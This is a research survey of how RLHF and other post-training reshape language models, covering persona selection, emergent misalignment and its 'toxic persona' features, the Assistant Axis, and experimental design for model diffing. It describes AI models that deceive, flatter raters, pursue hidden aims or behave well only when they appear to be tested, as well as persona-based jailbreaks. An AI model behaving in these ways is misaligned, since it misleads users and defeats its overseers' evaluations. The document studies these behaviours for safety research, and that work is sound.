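The superficial alignment hypothesis also supports a broader claim, that post-training changes how often a model uses abilities it already has. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this view as common among developers. For example, a base model can write good code but often writes poor code because poor code is a likely continuation of the prompt. On this view, training strengthens existing routes through the network without building new ones. The formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty is consistent with this view, since it only reweights answers the starting model could already give.

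*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that *LIMA* and its successors mostly tested chat, where a change of style goes a long way. Reasoning tasks might require more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, attribute much of this dispute to vague definitions. They propose measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

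`C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, is at least δ }`

Here T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a computer program. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of weight changes. In these terms, the hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough to reach the target score.

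The programs were often very short. Base models scored between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent on school mathematics, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2 per cent. Post-training made good performance even easier to reach. The base version of Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, while the post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues caution that post-training included training data for this benchmark, which could partly explain the difference.

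The amount of information isn't enough to determine what kind of change it made. "Agree with whoever is asking" takes only 28 characters, so a short program could make a model flatter people as easily as it could make it good at mathematics. A behaviour would count against the account if the trained model showed it and no practical amount of prompting or sampling could draw it from the base model. Marks and colleagues cite mixed results on whether fine-tuning can teach new abilities. Language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Whether reinforcement learning can do more than elicit existing abilities is a separate dispute.

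### Selecting a character

To predict text well, a base model has to predict what many kinds of people, real and fictional, would write. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the system behaves. They call this the persona selection model and credit earlier versions, including those Andreas and janus published in 2022.

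Persona selection is a more specific version of the claim that training changes frequencies. What becomes more frequent is a whole character, so rewarding one trait should also change the traits that usually accompany it. In the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. Each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model starts with three possible characters and sees examples of wrong advice about car repairs:

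| Character | Starting probability | Chance of giving wrong advice | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent assistant | 97% | 2% | 45% | 2% |
| Joker | 2% | 90% | 41% | 80% |
| Malicious adviser | 1% | 60% | 14% | 18% |

These numbers are invented, and real training needs many more examples. But they show how bad advice about cars could make a model more malicious on every subject. The same reasoning also explains inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the bad behaviour. All three characters might give wrong advice on request, so the examples would no longer favour the malicious one. Marks and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code with such prompts do not become broadly misaligned.

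A character would correspond to one or more directions in activation space that stay active throughout an answer. The account would be less plausible if training on one trait left closely associated traits unchanged, or if the new behaviour persisted after researchers removed the supposed persona features.

### Emergent misalignment and persona features

Most of the evidence about persona features comes from studies of emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each area they generated 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They tested the fine-tuned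 models on 44 prompts and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Wrong advice in every area produced broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. After training on bad car advice, for instance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obvious errors. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so it doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

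Reinforcement learning could produce the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it too became misaligned. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. Some of the trained models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

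To look for that representation, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They compared each feature's strength before and after fine-tuning and kept 1,000 that had grown stronger. They then steered the original model with each one, limiting incoherent answers to 10 per cent, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

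The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. It also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. When the researchers mixed good and bad training data, its activity rose at 5 per cent bad data, a level at which the behavioural test detected no misalignment. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm.

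The misalignment was easy to reverse. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misalignment to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead reduced it to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps, but after longer training that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health advice may therefore have suppressed the broad misalignment but left some of the tendency to write insecure code, which would fit a combination of persona selection and suppression.

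One reason for caution is that different bad datasets produced different kinds of misbehaviour, and no single feature matched any of them. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Another is that real mistakes written by people had much less effect than synthetic bad advice. Once the researchers excluded noticeably incoherent models, the safety-trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time after training on human-written data.

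Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent in aligned models and lowered it close to the original rates in misaligned ones. They then searched a million web documents for text connected to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The stories help show what the features represent, but don't prove that such stories created them.

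*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a group of persona directions before creating any misaligned model, and compares their effects with those of random directions. This is stronger evidence that fine-tuning uses something the model already had than a search through a misaligned model's features would be. A sceptic could object that researchers who search millions of features will always find some that produce misalignment.

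Harmful fine-tuning might damage a model's ability to keep characters apart (collapse) rather than make one bad character more likely (selection). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve the base model's questionnaire answers for a range of characters. If the Assistant still became malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, selection could occur without collapse.

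### The Assistant persona

All of these experiments made a model worse, so they don't establish that RLHF also works by selecting a character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by studying the default persona of three post-trained models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Lu and colleagues asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and to answer 240 questions under five instructions per role, which gave 1,200 answers for each role. For each role, they averaged the activations over the answers in which the model played it, then looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters to professional roles such as evaluator and analyst, and the default Assistant was close to the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation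 of the default Assistant minus the average across the roles.

A version of this axis already exists in base models. When the researchers added it to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, completions of "My job is to" more often described helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants, and less often mentioned religious or spiritual purposes. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant partly from human characters the model had already learned, and added associations such as being an AI.

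The axis also affects safety. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that told the models to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. These produced harmful answers 65 to 89 per cent of the time, against 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the harmful questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers. To intervene only when necessary, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping:

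`h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)`

The vector v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest permitted value along it. In the earlier steering example, h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and the value along v is 2.6. With τ = 3, the formula adds 0.4 times v, which changes h to (3.24, 1.32) and raises the value to 3. If the value were already above 3, h would stay the same. Capping activations at several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without reducing overall performance on four capability benchmarks.

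Without capping, models sometimes left the Assistant persona during ordinary conversations. Lu and colleagues simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The models stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted a model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn.

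Distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. The angel and demon characters were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. So the axis measures how far a model has moved from its default character, but gives little information about which character has replaced it.

These experiments support persona selection as part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. Marks and colleagues cite research in which under 1 per cent of features were new after post-training, and some of those concerned refusal. They acknowledge that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones. When a model behaves in ways no person would, they often attribute this to its limited ability to portray the Assistant. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

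### A new aim

Training might also install an aim that doesn't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to maximise user engagement. It might learn to estimate which character would hold a user's attention and then switch to that one. The system would then pursue engagement even though no character had that aim. They call this the router view. In a more extreme version, the "shoggoth" view, the underlying network has goals of its own and merely plays the Assistant.

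In their example of deception, a developer trains a model to answer knowledgeably but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies about them, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. A probe for lying might detect Alice but not flag Bob, although users would get the same misleading answer from both.

Some evidence suggests that a model's preferences can extend beyond the Assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that promised one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, then let the model fill in the result. When heads led to a task that Claude usually prefers and tails to a harmful one, the model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The base model was typically close to even across many versions of the test. This could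 mean that the network has preferences of its own, or that the Assistant's traits leak into other text.

If a model has learned to please the rater, it would need to represent what the rater is likely to approve of and use that to choose an answer. Anthropic researchers have trained a model with a hidden objective of this kind to see whether auditors could find it. This explanation predicts that the model's answers will follow the rater's preferences when those preferences change. If a model gives the same answers whatever it learns about the rater, it probably isn't choosing them based on what the rater would approve of.

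### Good behaviour tied to signs of testing

A model could also learn to behave well only under certain conditions. The forum post *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* describes how RLHF might cause this by accident. Suppose subtle flattery slightly raises a model's average reward. The base model has already learned flattery and deceit from human writing, so reinforcement learning can reuse them. Training might then favor pretending to be honest over being honest, and the model might stop pretending once it no longer appeared to be in training.

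This argument is not based on an experiment, but researchers have shown that training can make behaviour depend on signs of testing. Marks and colleagues describe work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

If this explanation is right, the network has a representation of being tested that influences whether the model behaves well or badly, and removing it should make behaviour worse. It would count against the explanation if researchers could strongly increase or decrease this representation without affecting behaviour, and behaviour also stayed the same in realistic settings.

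*Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* suggests locating the circuits that a base model uses to portray deceitful people, then examining them in repeated snapshots during RLHF. Their activity should fall, except when the conversation involves lying. If it rises in ordinary answers, the post recommends abandoning the training run and starting again. It also warns against training on the measurement. This method depends on the model reusing those circuits, and would not detect the kind of deception in the Alice and Bob example.

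### Which accounts can hold together

Suppression can work through the first few words of an answer, for instance by making a refusal the most likely opening. Suppression is also compatible with persona selection, because the characters that training didn't select may remain available. Finding a few new features would rule out only the strictest version of the claim that training merely reweights what the base model already did.

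Persona selection and a new aim can be hard to tell apart, since the selected character might be eager to please. An aim that belongs to the Assistant character should weaken when the model plays someone else, such as a rude critic, but an aim that controls the choice of character should persist. Dependence on signs of testing is compatible with any of the other explanations, because it concerns when a behaviour appears. One model may also have learned different behaviours in different ways.

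The predictions below are therefore tendencies, and a single measurement will seldom settle the matter:

| Account | Where weights change | Which token positions change | New features | Return of old behaviour under harmless training | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Mostly in parts that block the old behaviour | Where the old behaviour would appear | Perhaps a blocking feature; old features remain | Fast | Old behaviour returns if nothing triggers the block |
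| Opening words | A change near the output can be enough | Mainly the first few | None needed | Fast | Fails after a bad opening |
| Higher frequency | Small changes to existing routes | Where the model chooses between answers | Few or none | Fast if the data resemble pretraining text | Drifts towards the base model's habits |
| Persona selection | Parts that set the character | Throughout the answer | Few; existing persona features change strength | Depends on the character the data suggest | Acts as the selected character would |
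| New aim | Parts that link expected approval to choices | Where approval affects the choice | Possibly some for the aim | Slow if the data still reward the aim | Pursues the aim by new means |
| Test cues | Parts that link signs of testing to choices | From the cue onwards | Possibly none; existing test features gain influence | May need no training, only the absence of a cue | Good only when the setting resembles a test |

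### Working through sycophancy

The model discussed earlier now accepts false claims 5 per cent of the time, down from 40. Its developer might have rewarded corrections only on factual questions, such as when a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

A researcher can start by restoring the old weights in one group of layers at a time. Suppose restoring the middle layers brings agreement back to 35 per cent, while restoring the output layer has no effect. That counts against a change confined to the output layer, but the middle layers could contain a block, a persona or a new aim.

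The next test is to start the answer with "Yes, that's right" and let the model continue. If it usually goes on to correct the user, training changed more than the opening words. The researcher can also compare activations later in the answer, because a more candid character should affect activations throughout, including in answers to users who have made no mistake.

Features may help distinguish suppression from persona selection. Under suppression, features that represent the user's opinion should still push the model towards agreement until something cancels their effect. Under persona selection, features for candid or critical characters should become stronger, and steering with them should increase candour on other subjects. If the base model already had these features, the wider change in behaviour, not their presence, will distinguish persona selection from a simple increase in frequency.

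The researcher could then fine-tune the model on a thousand recipes. If agreement rises from 5 to 30 per cent within a few dozen steps, the old tendency was probably still there. But training on recipes might also raise agreement by changing the character or making the model more like its base version, so a rapid rise doesn't prove that the tendency had been suppressed.

An unfamiliar task distinguishes more of the explanations. Suppose a user presents a business plan with an obvious flaw and calls it brilliant. A model with a candid character should point out the flaw. A model with a narrow block on false factual claims may praise the plan, because nothing triggers the block. A model that has the goal of pleasing the rater may also praise it, if it learned in training that people enjoy praise.

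To distinguish these last two, the researcher can change only the description of the rater. If the model criticises a plan for a rater who values bluntness and praises the same plan for one who values encouragement, that is evidence of a new aim, although a character who is eager to please would do the same. Repeating the test while the model plays a rude critic would help to separate the two explanations. Finally, the researcher can add or remove signs that the conversation is a test. If the model is candid only when those signs are present, the 5 per cent figure describes only how it behaves when it appears to be under test.

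## Choosing the models, checkpoints and controls

Suppose a researcher compares the sycophantic model before and after RLHF, which cut its acceptance of false claims from 40 to 5 per cent, and finds that one direction in the residual stream has grown stronger. The preferences may have caused this, since the developer rewarded corrections, but so could the thousands of training steps or the model's movement away from its starting point. To attribute the change to the preferences, the researcher needs to compare this model with one that went through the same training without those preferences.

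### Production models and model organisms

Production models matter most for safety, and they sometimes behave in ways that research models don't. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted how often a writing tic, a particular construction, appears in Mandarin text. Models that companies offer through an API used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human writing. Ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times, so a researcher who studied only those ten would find little to explain.

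Outsiders rarely get a production model's weights, let alone its earlier checkpoints. Its developer has both, but still doesn't know what a comparison should find. This caused trouble in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, where a crosscoder seemed to find thousands of features unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but most of them turned out to be in the base version too.

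Researchers can check such methods on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known property, such as belief in a false fact, so that they know what a comparison should find. But a property implanted by narrow training may be much easier to find than the effects of RLHF.

### What narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) measured how easy it is, using 33 organisms built on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from synthetic documents. Six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Another six played a guessing game in which they hid a word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on sequences of numbers.

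The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text. At the middle layer, they subtracted one model's activations from the other's and averaged the result separately for each of the first five tokens:

`δ_j = average over texts of [ h_j(fine-tuned) − h_j(original) ]`

The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. The researchers turned the vector into words with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt about repeating words and records which tokens the model then predicts. At the most informative position for each model, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Steering with δ also made answers to unrelated questions resemble that data. For example, the cat-loving model brought up cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

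Minder and colleagues then asked an agent based on GPT-5 to work out what each organism had learned. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had found the general subject or behaviour, and higher grades required specific details.

| What the agent received | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Results from δ, and no chance to question the models | 82% | 24% |
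| Results from δ, and 5 prompts to try on both models | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, and 50 prompts to try on both models | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. Every training sample shares a topic, so a constant push towards that topic always helps prediction. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activations along δ with the same part of the original model's activations. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tried. It improved predictions on ordinary text in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the trace is overfitting, but made them worse in Gemma 3 1B.

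If overfitting is the cause, more varied data should weaken the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added up to 80,000 samples of pretraining text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agents' average grades fell below 2. But training also instilled the false facts less strongly, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace disappeared after the smallest addition. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model learning less. In the misaligned organisms, mixing in ordinary chat data weakened the trace but left most of the misalignment, and the agent could still read the weakened trace. Removing δ during training with concept ablation fine-tuning helped only modestly.

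In another comparison, the researchers subtracted the *base* model's activations from the organism's, so the difference included all of the chat training as well as the false fact. Across five facts and two models, the agent identified the narrow training about as well as before. Training on 40,000 documents about cakes had therefore left a more readable trace than all of the chat training, which is a warning for research on RLHF.

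Minder and colleagues expect ordinary post-training, with its varied data and several objectives, to leave much weaker and more distributed traces. They also examined three vision-language models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images. These models showed almost no trace, although the agent could still describe the training in some cases. A method should therefore at least work on a narrow organism, but that doesn't show it will work on RLHF. A harder test would mix ordinary data into the organism's training and check that the implanted property survives.

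### Open model families

A researcher can study realistic post-training in models whose makers publish a checkpoint after each stage. These are some of the families available in late 2026:

| Model | Stages after the base model, in order | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1B to 32B) | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | An older family, from 2024 and 2025 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | Supervised training starts from a reasoning model |
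| Tülu 3 8B | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | Meta hasn't published the base model's pretraining data |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised, reinforcement learning, DPO, self-distillation | Reinforcement learning comes before DPO |
| InternLM2 7B | Supervised, RLHF | No DPO stage |
| K2-Horizon 375B | Five reinforcement-learning experts, merging, supervised | Supervised training comes last |

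*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) gives the exact checkpoint names for the OLMo and Tülu families. Olmo 3 is the most convenient starting point because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (*Olmo 3*, 2025) released the data for every stage. It dates from November 2025, but its maker, Ai2, listed no successor in its news between August and November 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026) also released their preference pairs. Large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, are available too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes 380 checkpoints across six models, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers a model with separate supervised, DPO and reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

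Most of these families don't include RLHF in the original sense. Their reinforcement learning mainly rewards answers that a program can check, and human or AI preferences enter through DPO. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 checkpoints from seven families, identifies InternLM2's chat model as trained with online RLHF. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Olmo 3's final training stage has no KL penalty, so the formula for the ideal model under such a penalty doesn't describe the resulting model.

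A researcher should also check which weights each stage started from. Supervised training for Olmo 3's Instruct model began from the supervised checkpoint of its reasoning model, Think, although the two look like separate branches. The difference between Instruct and the base model therefore includes the effects of some reasoning training. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models make risky choices, suggests that the first supervised stage may cause most of the difference between the two variants. *Coopshift* found a similar problem in SmolLM2, where the supervised model's listed parent has a longer context window than the published base model.

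Some model families allow useful comparisons without any new training. Meta's Instruct model and Tülu 3 both come from Llama 3.1 8B, and *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) includes both among its 13 checkpoints. Six Olmo 3 models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, so researchers can study its effects without supervised training or DPO.

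Prompts can create differences between models that have nothing to do with the weights. Base models often need a few example answers before they respond sensibly, and the examples may teach them a format. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) therefore tested base models with two versions of the same three examples, one without lists or other formatting marks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* started answers from the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 with an empty reasoning section, to separate the effect of writing out the reasoning from the effect of the trained weights.

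Released checkpoints can show at which stage a feature changed, but not why. Between Olmo 3's supervised and DPO checkpoints, the prompts, answers and loss all changed, and Ai2 published only one run. To separate these causes, a researcher has to train new versions from the supervised checkpoint.

### Full fine-tuning or low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to selected matrices:

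`W′ = W + B·A`

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Together they have 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. This saves memory but limits the correction to 16 independent directions. A researcher who finds that training made a low-rank change may have found only the limit that the adapter imposed.

Most of the model organisms that Minder and colleagues studied used LoRA, so the readable traces might have come from the adapters. They retrained three small models on three false facts with full fine-tuning and found slightly stronger traces. Adapters are therefore a reasonable choice for a pilot, at least for this kind of measurement. The main comparison should use full fine-tuning if it is meant to show where or how RLHF changes the weights.

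### What each control rules out

**Supervised training on the preferred answers** shows how much of the effect comes from training on good answers. If it strengthens the same direction as DPO, that change doesn't require rejected answers or information about which of two answers people preferred.

**Shuffled preference labels** mark a random answer in each pair as preferred, leaving the pairs themselves unchanged. Training on them shows what the text and the training procedure do without any information about preferences. Ettinger and colleagues mention that this control is useful in reinforcement learning because meaningless rewards can improve scores as much as correct ones if earlier training data contained the evaluation questions.

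With DPO, shuffling has a side effect. Let d be the quantity inside the loss, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards one answer in a pair. Random labels give an average loss of:

`L = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)`

This is 0.69 when d = 0 and 0.81 when d = 1, so apart from any gain from memorising individual labels, the loss is lowest when the model stays where it started. A shuffled DPO run may therefore change little because there is nothing to learn. For RLHF, the researcher can instead train a reward model on shuffled labels and optimise against its arbitrary scores. This can change the model a lot without teaching it anything about preferences.

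**Matching KL divergence from the starting model** prevents a researcher from mistaking more training for a different kind of training. In the door example, the starting model refused half the time and 73 per cent of labellers preferred the refusal. Supervised training on the preferred answers, if run long enough, would produce 73 per cent refusals at a KL divergence of 0.11. DPO with β = 0.5 would produce 88 per cent at 0.33. If the refusal direction is stronger after DPO, the larger divergence might explain it. A fairer comparison uses the DPO checkpoint at 0.11, where the model also refuses 73 per cent of the time. The two models then behave identically on this prompt, so any difference in their activations there must come from how they reached that behaviour.

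Two models can have the same average divergence but differ in how it is spread across prompts. A divergence of 10 on one prompt in 100 and zero on the rest gives the same average as a divergence of 0.1 on every prompt. The researcher should measure both models on the same prompts and check how the divergence is spread across them.

**Repeated seeds** show how much the result depends on chance. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave each of 75 base models with 1 billion parameters the same safety training in two runs that differed only in the order of the training examples. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

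Two safety-trained copies of the same base model failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. When the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The strongest of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67 per cent of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27 per cent of pairs whose pretraining seeds differed.

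The order of the post-training examples mattered more for how *often* models failed, explaining 19 per cent of the variation in that rate. Measuring how often a model fails therefore requires several post-training seeds. General claims about which prompts break a model also require several pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues released their safety-trained models, so others can test whether internal changes follow the same pattern.

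The matching control for adversarial training is a model trained for **the same number of steps on ordinary data**. A model trained on 500 batches of attacks has also trained on 500 more batches of good answers, so the control trains on the same answers for the same number of steps, but with the original prompts.

These runs add work, though perhaps less than a mistaken conclusion would. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of supervised training and reinforcement learning, reports that each of its controls took a few hours of compute and changed a conclusion the researchers had already written down.

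### A design with 150 models

The following design is an illustration, and its results are invented. A researcher starts from one supervised checkpoint that accepts false claims 40 per cent of the time, and trains it in five ways. Each method, or arm, uses three seeds and saves ten checkpoints:

`5 arms × 3 seeds × 10 checkpoints = 150 models`

With 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, these would take up about 2.1 terabytes.

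All five arms use the same set of questions and pairs of answers. In the adversarial arm, an attacker rewrites the user's message to make agreement as likely as possible, for instance by having the user claim to be a professor. The model then trains on the same correction as in the supervised arm. The researcher compares checkpoints at a KL divergence of about 0.1. The arm with shuffled labels never reaches that divergence, so the researcher uses its final checkpoint.

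| Arm | False claims accepted, by seed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on preferred answers | 22%, 25%, 28% | 25% |
| DPO | 8%, 10%, 12% | 10% |
| DPO with shuffled labels | 37%, 39%, 41% | 39% |
| RLHF, with a reward model trained on the same pairs | 5%, 12%, 19% | 12% |
| Adversarial training | 11%, 14%, 17% | 14% |

DPO and shuffled DPO used the same text and loss, so the 29-point difference between them isolates the effect of the preference labels. The two arms didn't diverge equally, so the researcher should also compare them early in training, when their divergences are closer. Supervised training on the preferred answers achieved about half of DPO's improvement, which suggests that learning from comparisons also helped.

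RLHF and DPO used the same preferences, so comparing them isolates the effect of reinforcement learning as far as this design allows. Their averages differ by only 2 points, while the RLHF seeds differ by up to 14, so these results give no reason to think the two methods affect sycophancy differently. A larger difference might have come partly from the source of the answers, because RLHF trains on answers the model has just written, while standard DPO uses a fixed set. The researcher could make the sources more similar by building DPO pairs from the current model's own answers.

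The adversarial and supervised arms differ only in the users' messages. The 11-point gap could come from the attacker's search for difficult messages or from the greater variety of messages in the adversarial arm. A sixth arm with randomly rewritten messages would separate these explanations. Because difficult messages usually produce larger updates, the researcher should compare the two arms both at equal KL and after the same number of steps.

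The same contrasts work for internal measurements, such as the strength of the direction the researcher noticed at the beginning. If that strength grows as much under shuffled labels as under real ones, the growth probably has little to do with preferences. If it grows in both the supervised and DPO arms, but more under DPO at equal KL, learning from comparisons probably contributed.

The ten checkpoints from one run aren't independent, so 150 models provide only three independent results for each arm. The checkpoints are useful for matching KL and for seeing whether the internal change comes before or after the change in behaviour. All 15 runs start from the same pretrained model. Given what Chang and colleagues found, a researcher with money left over would learn more from repeating the DPO and shuffled arms on a second base model than from running a fourth seed on the first.

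## Locating the change in weights, layers and tokens

A researcher who has trained a set of models like the one above can start by subtracting one checkpoint's weights from another's. This needs no prompts and takes minutes, but it doesn't show what the changed weights do. To find that out, the researcher has to run both models on the same text, then either copy activations between them or compare their predictions token by token.

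### Weight differences

For a single weight matrix, the difference is:

`ΔW = W_trained − W_start`

Subtracting a layer's weight matrix before training from its weight matrix after training gives a difference matrix. The size of this matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Its sparsity is the share of entries that equal zero, which is the share of weights that training left unchanged. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change the layer's output. A rank-1 difference changes the output along the same line for every input.

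*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured sparsity in published checkpoints. It counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek Math 7B | 68.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from a base model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
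| Supervised fine-tuning, several models | 6–15% |

Nearly every layer had a similar share of unchanged weights, so these weights don't tie the change to a particular part of the network. The exceptions were the normalisation layers, which hardly changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run but let only the weights that had changed the first time move. The second model did at least as well as the first on every test, and 94 per cent of its weights equalled the first model's. With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all of them did. (That last result means less if training moved most weights by under 0.0001 to begin with.)

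The number of weights that change seems to depend more on the source of the training answers than on the algorithm. Supervised training on the model's own answers, filtered for correctness, left about 90 per cent of weights unchanged. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left less than 8 per cent unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a reinforcement-learning run made almost no difference, with 68.8 per cent unchanged against 69.8 per cent. So a sparse update after DPO and a dense one after supervised training may reflect where the answers came from rather than the preference labels.

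### Numerical precision and apparent sparsity

Many of these "unchanged" weights may have moved by amounts too small to record. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, the smallest change BF16 can record is roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. At a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, one training step moves a weight by around 0.000003, so this weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

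Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99 per cent kept the same BF16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model across five reinforcement-learning setups, and attributes it to the conversion from 32-bit numbers to BF16.

These figures are for single steps, but small changes can add up over a whole run because the training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared finished models, using a test suited to BF16. A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 is unreliable because a weight of 0.0001 could change by 9 per cent and still count as unchanged. With their test, reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged.

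The two kinds of training therefore still differ, but it is safer to say that reinforcement learning changes most weights very little than that it leaves them unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity in the weight changes disappeared. They also cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which it mostly disappeared once the weights were stored as 32-bit numbers.

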